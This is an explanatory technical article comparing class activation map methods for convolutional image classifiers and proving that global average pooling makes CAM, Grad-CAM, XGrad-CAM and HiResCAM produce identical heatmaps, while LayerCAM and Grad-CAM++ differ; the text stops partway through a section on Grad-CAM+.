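# Whether class activation map methods give distinct explanations across convolutional network architectures

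## How class activation maps are computed, and when two count as the same

Class activation map (CAM) methods are techniques for explaining the predictions of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. Given an image and a class such as "dog", a CAM method produces a heatmap, a grid of numbers whose high values mark the regions that raised the network's score for that class. Software usually overlays this grid on the image in colour. Researchers use it to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that appears with it. For example, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token.

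Bolei Zhou and colleagues published the original class activation map method in 2016, and many variants have followed, each with its own name and formula. On some networks, several of these formulas produce the same heatmap. A user who gets matching heatmaps from three variants may therefore have run one method three times, and in that case the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Whether this has happened depends on the formulas, the network's architecture, and how one defines "the same".

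### From image to class score

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values, often 224 × 224. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, which is one channel of the layer's output. Later layers apply further filters to these feature maps, and the grids usually shrink. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely studied network, each feature map has 14 × 14 positions (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, *Grad-CAM*, 2016). Draelos and Carin tested a modified ResNet-34 that ends in 512 feature maps. Feature maps keep the layout of the image, so a value in the top left corner still corresponds to the top left region of the image, which makes it possible to turn feature maps into a heatmap.

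Most convolutional layers also apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its outputs are therefore never negative, which matters for several comparisons below.

A CAM method uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last, called the target layer. The feature map of channel $k$ is $A^k$, its value at row $i$ and column $j$ is $A^k_{ij}$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in it. The class score $y$ is the network's raw output for the chosen class, before softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. The head is the part of the network between the target layer and $y$.

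The head has to turn a stack of grids into a single number, and networks do this in different ways. In one common design, global average pooling (GAP) replaces each feature map by its mean $F_k$, and one fully connected layer then adds up the means with a weight $w_k$ for each channel and a constant $b$:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad y = \sum_k w_k F_k + b$$

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have heads of this kind. Because they average each feature map, a strong response contributes equally to the class score wherever it occurs in the image. Another design skips the averaging and gives every position of every feature map its own weight, so a filter's response can raise the class score in the centre of the image and lower it at the edge. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so the effect of one activation also depends on the values of the others.

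Most CAM methods measure that effect with the gradient of the class score,

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

which is the rate at which $y$ changes when the activation at that position rises slightly. One backward pass through the head yields all these values at once. The choice of $y$ as the starting point is itself a convention. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, discusses both the raw score and the softmax probability and notes that Grad-CAM typically uses the raw score. A probability for "dog" falls when the score for "cat" rises, so its gradient mixes in evidence about other classes. Two people can run one method on one image and get different maps because they differentiated different outputs.

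### Six formulas

Most methods in the family add up the feature maps with one weight per channel and differ only in how they set the weights, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) observes. The original method, CAM, takes its weights straight from the final fully connected layer. Below, $L_{ij}$ is the value of the raw map at one position:

$$L^{\text{CAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The formula comes from changing the order of summation. With a GAP head, the class score is the average of $L^{\text{CAM}}_{ij}$ over all positions, plus the constant $b$, so $L^{\text{CAM}}_{ij}$ is the part of the score that comes from position $(i,j)$, up to the factor $1/Z$. But the formula needs a single class weight per channel, which a network without a GAP head doesn't have. Using CAM on such a network requires replacing the head and retraining.

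Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the class weight by the spatial mean of the gradient, which exists for any differentiable head:

$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

Draelos and Carin object to the mean. A channel's contribution $\alpha_k A^k$ always has the same relative heights as the feature map itself, or the same heights with every sign reversed. If the head treats a response at the centre as evidence for the class and the same response at the edge as evidence against it, the mean blurs the two together. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation at each position and only then sums over channels:

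$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

When the head is one fully connected layer, the gradient at a position equals the weight at that position. The HiResCAM map then consists of the products that the network adds up to get its score, and its values sum to $y - b$, the score minus the bias. This is why HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations the network used. The guarantee does not extend to heads with several fully connected layers.

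XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel but changes the kind of mean. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, started from two requirements. Under "sensitivity", a channel's total contribution to the map should equal the fall in the class score when that channel is set to zero. Under "conservation", the whole map should sum to the class score. They looked for the weights that violate the two requirements least and arrived at a mean of the gradient in which strong activations count for more:

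$$L^{\text{XGrad-CAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k \beta_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, g^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

The solution is approximate because it ignores two leftover terms. Fu and colleagues found that these terms were small on average over 1,000 images in the last spatial layers of five networks, but rather large in shallow layers. XGrad-CAM is also closer to HiResCAM than it looks, because multiplying $\beta_k$ by the sum of the feature map cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of gradient times activation. Each channel therefore contributes the same total to both maps, and the methods differ only in how they distribute that total across the image.

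LayerCAM has a different purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted usable maps from earlier layers, where the grids are finer, so that they could locate objects more precisely. The formula, as TorchCAM's *Interpretability methods*, the documentation of a software library for these methods, gives it, is HiResCAM with every negative gradient set to zero first:

$$L^{\text{LayerCAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k \text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}$$

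Grad-CAM++ is the most elaborate of the six. Its motivation is that a plain mean of the gradient may localise badly when several instances of an object appear in different places. It discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient $a^k_{ij}$:

$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM++}}_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

The coefficient comes from second and third derivatives. In a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs, those derivatives of $y$ are zero almost everywhere, and the coefficient would be zero divided by zero. Grad-CAM++ avoids this by using squares and cubes of the gradient in their place, a substitution that, as Cai points out, holds only if the score passes through an exponential function:

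$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2\,(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3 \sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

The indices $p,q$ run over all positions of the same feature map. Where the gradient is positive, the fraction reduces to $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq})$, which damps large gradients on strongly active channels.

Most of the differences between the methods come from two choices. A method can average the gradient over positions, which gives each channel a single weight, or keep a separate weight at each position. It can also either remove negative gradients before summing the channels or keep them.

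| | Negative gradients kept | Negative gradients removed |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per channel | CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
| One weight per position | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |

Averaging the gradients over positions has no effect when the gradient is the same at every position, as it is in front of a GAP head. Discarding negative gradients can change the map on any network. If one channel contributes 5 at some position and another contributes −4, HiResCAM gives that position a value of 1 and LayerCAM gives it 5, because LayerCAM leaves out evidence against the class.

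A program does not always use the formula that its method's name suggests. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations of Grad-CAM use only the positive gradients to compute the weights. These implementations belong in the right-hand column of the table, despite their name.

Some variants do not use gradients. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map in turn and weights the map by the masked image's class score. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and weights the map by the resulting fall in the class score. Eigen-CAM, as *MetaCAM* (2023) describes it, computes the principal components of the feature maps, the patterns that account for most of their variation, and does not use the class. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are slow because they need a separate run of the network for every feature map. Fu and colleagues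 timed Ablation-CAM at 0.735 seconds per image on VGG-16, against 0.021 for Grad-CAM.

### Post-processing

The raw map is small and can contain negative numbers. Three steps usually turn it into the picture a user sees. First, a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because they are interested only in features with a positive influence on the class, and they report that without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and localised worse. The program then scales the map to the range from 0 to 1 by dividing by the largest value, sometimes after subtracting the smallest. Finally, it enlarges the map to the size of the image, often by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels as weighted averages of their neighbours. Enlargement adds no information, so a 224 × 224 heatmap made from a 14 × 14 map has 50,176 pixels but no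 more information than the map's 196 numbers.

A miniature network shows how much these steps can hide. Let the target layer have one feature map with two positions, whose values are 3 and 1. The head multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by −2 and adds the results, so the class score is 1 and the gradients are 1 and −2. CAM does not apply, since the head has no single weight for the channel. The other five methods give the following, with scaling by the largest value:

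| Method | Weight | Raw map | After post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.17 | 0.5, 0.17 | 1, 0.33 |
| HiResCAM | 1 and −2 | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| LayerCAM | 1 and 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

The raw maps all differ, but only three distinct maps remain after post-processing, and Grad-CAM's is blank even though the first position raised the score by 3. The other scaling rule, which subtracts the smallest value first, leaves fewer distinct maps because XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also end up at 1, 0. The example overstates how much those two methods agree, because with a single channel, every method that uses one positive weight per channel must return a multiple of the same feature map. With hundreds of channels, the weights determine how the feature maps mix, so methods that set them differently will generally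 produce maps of different shapes.

### Five grades of sameness

"The two methods gave the same result" can mean any of the following, from strict to loose.

1. Equal raw maps. The two methods return the same number at every position before any post-processing.
2. Equal up to a constant factor. One raw map is a positive multiple of the other. The factor must be the same at every position, though it may change from image to image.
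3. Equal after post-processing. The finished heatmaps match, whatever the raw maps were.
4. Equal ranking. The finished heatmaps order the positions in the same way from hottest to coldest, but the values differ.
5. Equal score on a metric. Some measure of quality gives both methods the same number.

Methods with different names can produce identical raw maps. Cai lists a variant called Grad-CAM Elementwise, which multiplies gradient by activation and then sets negative products to zero. LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. If the target layer ends in a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter and the two methods give the same raw map.

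Two maps that differ only by a constant factor look the same once they are scaled for display as heatmaps. Draelos and Carin compare CAM with HiResCAM on a GAP head and find that the maps differ by a factor of $1/Z$, which the scaling removes. The factor does matter when comparing raw values, for instance to check whether a map's values sum to the class score.

In the miniature network, HiResCAM and LayerCAM produce equal maps only after post-processing. Their raw maps, (3, −2) and (3, 0), are not multiples of each other, but the ReLU changes the −2 to 0. XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM match in this network only in ranking the first position above the second.

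Each of the first three grades guarantees the next one down, but equal ranking guarantees equal scores only on metrics that depend only on the order of the pixels. A deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the prediction changes, can be such a metric, but many published tests also use the values. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum. That threshold keeps both positions in XGrad-CAM's map of (1, 0.33) but only one in HiResCAM's map of (1, 0), so the boxes differ. Fu and colleagues ran a masking test that also depends on the values, because they masked the top 20% of pixels in proportion to their values.

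In the other direction the inference fails completely. The pointing game is a common metric that looks only at the hottest point of a heatmap and records a hit if that point lies on the object. Take an image with four regions, of which only the first contains the object, and two heatmaps:

| | Object | Background | Background | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
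| Another map | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both maps score a hit, though one is confined to the object and the other covers nearly the whole image. If this happened on every image in a dataset, both methods would score 100%.

These grades compare two maps of one image. Two methods have a structural identity when an architecture forces them to give the same map for every image. The identity can hold at any of the first three grades, and a claim of identity should state which one. Maps that are only similar do not meet this definition, however high their correlation or other similarity score.

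### Agreement between methods, between networks and between classes

A heatmap depends on the image, the network, the target layer, the class and the method. The question here is whether Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the other methods give different maps when everything else stays fixed. Studies of CAM methods often address two similar questions, and their results are easy to mistake for answers to this one.

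One question is whether a single method gives the same explanation across networks. A formal version of this requirement, called "implementation invariance", is that two networks that return the same output for every input should also have identical explanations. Fu and colleagues state that gradient-based CAM methods break this rule, because their maps depend on the layer, and two networks can compute the same function with quite different layers. Separately trained networks seldom compute the same function, so if Grad-CAM highlights the head of a dog on one network and the grass on another, the networks may really rely on different regions. The match between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on each network is compatible with either agreement or disagreement across networks.

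Methods also differ in whether their maps change with the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should highlight the cat and not the dog. Eigen-CAM cannot do this because its computation does not use the class. Fu and colleagues tested four other methods on VGG-16 with 100 photographs that each contained objects of exactly two classes. They multiplied each heatmap by a finer pixel-level gradient image, showed the results to five people, and asked which class the picture highlighted. Viewers could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. They were right about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 70% for both XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, but only 31% for Grad-CAM++.

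Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give different maps on VGG-16. In the masking test, the average relative fall in the network's confidence was 0.469 for Grad-CAM and 0.491 for XGrad-CAM, and identical heatmaps would have produced identical falls. With five viewers and one network, a gap of one percentage point is too small to show whether the maps differ.

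## Proof that average pooling makes several methods identical

On a standard ResNet, unlike on VGG-16, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map because global average pooling directly follows the target layer. CAM also gives this map if a single fully connected layer comes after the pooling.

### The gradient in front of the pooling layer

Take a network whose last convolutional layer feeds into GAP and then into one fully connected layer. Written out in full, the class score is

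$$y = \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b$$

To find the gradient at one position, raise $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta$ and leave everything else alone. The mean $F_k$ rises by $\delta/Z$, because the changed value is one of $Z$ values in the average, and no other channel's mean moves. The final layer multiplies $F_k$ by $w_k$, so the score rises by $w_k\delta/Z$. In the notation of the chain rule,

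$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_k}\cdot\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w_k\cdot\frac{1}{Z}$$

The right-hand side contains neither $i$ nor $j$, so each channel's gradient has the same value at all $Z$ spatial positions. This value does not depend on the bias $b$, and it is the same for every image of a given size because the weights are fixed after training.

The rest is substitution. Grad-CAM takes the mean of $Z$ equal numbers, which is the number itself:

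$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w_k}{Z} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

XGrad-CAM takes a mean in which strong activations count for more, but a weighted mean of equal numbers is again that number:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,(w_k/Z)}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which is $w_k/Z$ everywhere. Therefore

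$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_{ij} = L^{\text{XGrad-CAM}}_{ij} = L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,L^{\text{CAM}}_{ij}$$

The three gradient methods have equal raw maps, which is the strictest grade of sameness. CAM's raw map is $Z$ times larger, or 49 times on a 7 × 7 grid, but post-processing removes this constant factor. For every image and class, all four methods therefore produce the same finished heatmap.

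If a channel's activations sum to zero, its XGrad-CAM weight is zero divided by zero. After a ReLU, this happens only when the whole feature map is zero, and such a map adds nothing to the heatmap whatever its weight. Programs that add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero change the other channels' weights very slightly, so their raw maps may differ from Grad-CAM's in the last decimal places.

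Selvaraju and colleagues proved the identity for CAM and Grad-CAM when they introduced Grad-CAM. They set Grad-CAM's channel weight equal to $w_k$ in the main text, then supply the missing factor of $1/Z$ in the appendix and note that normalisation removes it. In August 2020 Fu and colleagues stated that XGrad-CAM is identical to CAM on GAP networks, and reported that it performed the same as Grad-CAM in the last spatial layers of ResNet-101 and Inception_V3. Draelos and Carin then derived the gradient $w_k/Z$ for HiResCAM and combined it with the earlier result to show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide. They name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples of GAP networks. The claim covers these families with their standard heads, at the last convolutional layer, so anyone who replaces the head or picks an earlier layer has to check the condition again.

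The proof also changes the interpretation of one of the original Grad-CAM results. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how often a network's top prediction had the wrong class or a badly placed box. The error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM on a VGG-16 retrained with a GAP head. Grad-CAM would have produced the same map as CAM on the retrained network. The 0.69-point gap therefore reflects a difference between the networks, and possibly between the rules for drawing boxes, but it cannot show that Grad-CAM's formula is better than CAM's. The retrained network also classified images less accurately, with a top-1 error of 33.40% against 30.38% for the original.

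### A worked example

Let the target layer have three feature maps with four positions each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class weights are 2, −1 and 1, and the bias is zero. The channel means are 1.5, 0.75 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.75 + 1 = 3.25. Dividing the weights by $Z = 4$ gives gradients of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25, and each gradient is the same at all four positions of its map.

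Grad-CAM's average leaves these numbers as they are. For XGrad-CAM, the weight of the first channel is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / (4 + 2), which is again 0.5. All three gradient methods therefore do the following sums:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Raw map | After post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
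| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | −0.75 | 1 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

As grids, the shared raw map and the finished heatmap are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ -0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

CAM uses the weights without dividing them by 4, so its raw map has the values 8, 2, −1 and 4, but post-processing produces the same heatmap. The proof does not apply to LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++, because they discard the second channel's negative gradient before adding up the channels.

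The totals in the bottom row can be used to check XGrad-CAM's two requirements. Setting the first channel to zero lowers the score from 3.25 to 0.25, a fall of 3, which equals that channel's total in the map. Setting the second to zero raises the score by 0.75, which also matches its total. Fu and colleagues call this requirement "sensitivity". For most networks their weights meet it only approximately, because removing one channel can change the gradients of the others. With a linear head those gradients don't change, so the leftover term is zero. "Conservation", the requirement that the map sum to the score, also holds exactly when the bias is zero. Since the four methods give the same map here, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM meet both requirements as well as XGrad-CAM, which was designed to meet them.

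### Other heads after average pooling

The proof used the final linear layer only to say how the score changes with $F_k$. Suppose instead that any differentiable function $h$ turns the channel means into a score:

$$y = h(F_1, F_2, \dots, F_K)$$

Here $K$ is the number of channels, and $h$ may contain several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. A single activation can still affect the score only through the mean of its own channel, so

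$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial F_k}$$

This is again the same at every position, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM coincide whatever follows the pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues had already written the chain-rule step in a form that doesn't require a linear layer, although they used it only for the CAM architecture. Unlike with a linear layer, $\partial h/\partial F_k$ can now differ from image to image, so CAM has no fixed class weight $w_k$ to use.

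A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but this causes no trouble in practice. Software assigns the derivative a value there, and the backward pass through the pooling layer spreads the resulting gradient evenly over all positions.

The proof requires the pooling to follow the target layer directly. Even a ReLU between the two can break the equivalence, because a ReLU passes no gradient where its input is negative. Max pooling and heads that flatten the feature maps also break it, because they let an activation's effect depend on its position.

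In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) needed a version of the result for networks that predict angles. One of their networks estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. It outputs a sine and a cosine, which a fixed formula converts into an angle on a 24-hour clock. The head has a linear layer with two outputs, followed by tanh, which squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1. Draelos and Carin's proof covers the network only up to the linear layer, so it doesn't include the tanh or the conversion to an angle.

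For a single output, tanh multiplies every gradient by the same factor. If the worked example ended in a tanh, that factor would be about 0.006, because tanh is almost flat at 3.25. The raw map would shrink to roughly 0.012, 0.003, −0.0015 and 0.006, and scaling it would produce the same finished heatmap as before.

But Bin Zaqy and Bent do not explain a single output. Stretching the sine and cosine by the same factor leaves the predicted angle unchanged, so they combine the two gradients in a way that removes this kind of change:

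$$\hat{y}_{\cos}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_{\sin}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \hat{y}_{\sin}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_{\cos}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\sin}$ and $\hat{y}_{\cos}$ are the network's two outputs, which are fixed numbers for any given image. If the head starts with GAP, each output's gradient is spatially constant, so the combination is too. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore coincide when they use this combination in place of the usual gradient. The same argument applies to XGrad-CAM and to any other linear combination of output gradients whose coefficients do not depend on position.

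Bin Zaqy and Bent write that the tanh factor cancels when the map is normalised. This is true for a map of one output, but in the combined map the sine and cosine have separate factors. These change how much each gradient contributes, and normalisation can't undo that. The methods still coincide because each factor is the same at every position.

A softmax probability is also a function of the channel means, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM still produce identical maps when they differentiate it instead of the raw score. But these maps generally differ from CAM's, even with a single linear layer. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen class, the weight of channel $k$ becomes $p\,(w_k - \bar{w}_k)/Z$, where $\bar{w}_k$ is the average of that channel's weights over all classes, weighted by class probability. If Grad-CAM and HiResCAM match each other on a ResNet but don't match CAM, the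 program may have differentiated the probability instead of the raw score.

Spatially constant gradients also rule out a known fault of Grad-CAM. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that when the gradient varies across positions, Grad-CAM can violate the "dummy axiom", which requires that a feature with no effect on the output receive no credit. For example, if the output doesn't depend on the right half of a feature map, and the gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, Grad-CAM averages these to 0.5 and credits activations on both sides. With GAP in front of the head, a channel's gradient is zero either at every position or at none, so averaging cannot give credit to a position where the gradient is zero.

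### Networks that compute the map themselves

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, note that a network can apply the class weights at every position and then average, instead of averaging each feature map first, without changing the class score. The linear layer then becomes a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. For each class it outputs one grid, which is CAM's raw map, and the class score is the mean of that grid. In the worked example the grid holds 8, 2, −1 and 4, whose mean is 3.25.

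The rearrangement makes it easy to compute CAM for all classes at once, but a bias in the convolution can change the heatmap. A 1 × 1 convolution with a bias adds $b$ to every position, whereas the CAM formula and the gradient methods leave $b$ out. With a bias of 2, the example's grid would become 10, 4, 1 and 6, and the finished heatmap would be 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. The two heatmaps still rank the positions in the same order.

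In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) built a feature-aligned network in which even the weighting is unnecessary. Its last layer reserves a block of $R$ feature maps for each class, and the class score is the mean of all the values in that block. This is equivalent to a GAP head with weights fixed in advance at $1/R$ for the class's own maps and zero for all other maps.

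CAM's formula then reduces to an average of the $R$ maps. Farvardin and Chapman prove that Grad-CAM gives the same average. Their derivation lists the gradient as $1/R$, though differentiating a mean over $R$ maps with $Z$ positions each gives $1/(RZ)$. This error changes the result only by a constant factor, which disappears when the map is scaled for display. The feature maps come out of a ReLU and none of the weights is negative, so the final ReLU changes nothing. LayerCAM also has no negative gradients to discard, and it gives the same map on this network.

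The practical benefit is speed, because one forward pass yields the maps for all classes without a backward pass. Farvardin and Chapman compare the averaged features with Grad-CAM on a photograph of a stork and find a correlation of 1.0 in the last layer. The architecture guarantees this correlation, so it is a check on the code and is not evidence that the heatmap is a good explanation. They also compared the averaged features with two slower methods that repeatedly mask parts of the image, and the slower methods did better.

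Their theorem applies to the class scores before softmax converts them to probabilities. Differentiating a class's probability instead would bring in the other classes' feature maps with negative weights. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM would still agree with one another, but simply averaging one class's feature maps would no longer reproduce them.

### What the values of the shared map mean

With a linear head, the shared raw map sums to $y - b$, as HiResCAM's does, and each value is exactly how much its position adds to the score. In the worked example, setting the top-left activations to zero lowers the score from 3.25 to 1.25. The difference of 2 equals the map's value at that position.

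On these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM therefore share HiResCAM's guarantee of highlighting only locations the network used. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with this architecture or HiResCAM on any network that ends in one fully connected layer. Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, as they recommend in their title, does not change the explanation on a standard ResNet.

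With a deeper head the three gradient methods still agree, but the guarantee is gone. Keep the three feature maps and let the head have two ReLU units:

$$y = 4\,\text{ReLU}(F_1 - F_2) + 4\,\text{ReLU}(F_3 - F_1)$$

The first unit has the value 0.75 and the second is off, so the score is 3. All three methods return the raw map

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's values sum to the score. But setting the top left activations to zero turns the first unit off and the second one on, so the score drops by only 1, to 2, even though the map assigns 4 to that region. This happens because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and deleting a region is a large change. The three methods all use the same gradient, so their agreement doesn't reveal the problem.

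Post-processing weakens the interpretation even when the head is linear. The finished heatmap in the worked example sums to 1.75, which is neither the class score nor a probability. Its bottom left value is 0, although that position lowered the score by 0.25. According to Kim and colleagues, both effects violate basic requirements for an explanation: the values should add up to the output, and a value of zero should mean that the position had no influence.

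They raise a more awkward objection as well. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the CAM map. In their version of CAM the constant goes into the grid for each class, just like the bias of the 1 × 1 convolution. Leaving out the bias avoids that particular case, but the problem returns if one changes the weights. Add 2 to the second channel's weight for every class. All class scores rise by 2 × $F_2$, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. In the worked example the weights become 2, 1 and 1, and the finished heatmap becomes

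$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0.125 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second channel's contribution to the class changes from negative to positive, even though the classifier's predictions stay exactly the same. CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM all change together, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Finally, the proof starts at the target layer and does not cover how the network computes feature maps from pixels. Draelos and Carin treat enlarging the map to the size of the image as acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That justifies a rough correspondence between a cell of the map and a region of the image, but a cell can also respond to pixels well outside the square it covers. Two successive 3 × 3 convolutions make each output depend on a 5 × 5 patch of the input, and further layers widen the patch. In ResNet-18, each position in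 the last feature maps can depend on a window 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of a 224 × 224 image, but it covers a square only 32 pixels wide on the enlarged heatmap. If a response at the top left depends partly on an object at the bottom right, all four methods will highlight the top left.

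## Which variants stay different under average pooling

Global average pooling makes each channel's gradient the same at every position, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM produce the same map. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ discard negative gradients, which can still occur under pooling, so they usually give a different heatmap even on a standard ResNet.

### LayerCAM and Grad-CAM with positive gradients

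With one linear layer after the pooling, the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_k/Z$ everywhere, and LayerCAM's formula becomes

$$L^{\text{LayerCAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w_k}{Z}\right) A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k A^k_{ij}$$

LayerCAM sums only the feature maps with a positive class weight. If the activations come out of a ReLU, leaving out the other maps can never lower the total. The raw maps of LayerCAM and Grad-CAM are therefore equal only when every channel with a negative weight is zero across the whole image. The two methods are structurally identical only if this holds for every image. It always holds in the feature-aligned network of Farvardin and Chapman, because none of its fixed weights is negative, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

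In the example with three feature maps, the class weights are 2, −1 and 1, so LayerCAM leaves out the second map. Its raw map has the values 2, 1, 0 and 1, against 2, 0.5, −0.25 and 1 for Grad-CAM. After post-processing, LayerCAM gives the heatmap on the left and Grad-CAM the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

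The second channel's response at the top right lowers the class score. LayerCAM leaves this out and gives the region twice as much heat as Grad-CAM does. At the bottom left the heatmaps agree, but only because the final ReLU turns Grad-CAM's −0.25 into 0. The two finished heatmaps would be identical on an image where the negatively weighted channels respond only where no positively weighted channel does.

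The values in LayerCAM's map also no longer add up to the class score. Its raw map sums to 4, while the class score is 3.25. The extra 0.75 is the amount by which the second channel lowers the score.

Cai objects to LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ for this reason. Cai argues that each value in a map should be that position's share of the class score, so the ReLU should be applied only after evidence for and against the class has been summed over channels. Cai illustrates the problem with a ResNet-18 and a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The target class is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, to which the network assigns the lowest probability of any class. A good explanation should highlight neither animal. With a GAP head, LayerCAM can fail this test because even an absent class has some channels with positive weights, and LayerCAM shows where those channels respond while leaving out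 the channels that count against the class. Cai considers such methods good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations.

Whether a weight is positive or negative is partly arbitrary, though. Adding 2 to the second channel's weight for every class, as in the objection by Kim and colleagues, leaves the example with no negative weights, so LayerCAM returns the same map as Grad-CAM. In any linear layer, adding a large enough constant to each channel's weights makes them all positive. The two methods then give the same map for every image and class, while the classifier's probabilities do not change. How much the methods differ on a ResNet therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights training produced, as well as on what the network predicts.

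Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas, who wrote *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, use the name Grad-CAM+ for the implementations of Grad-CAM that keep only positive gradients. Its channel weight is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

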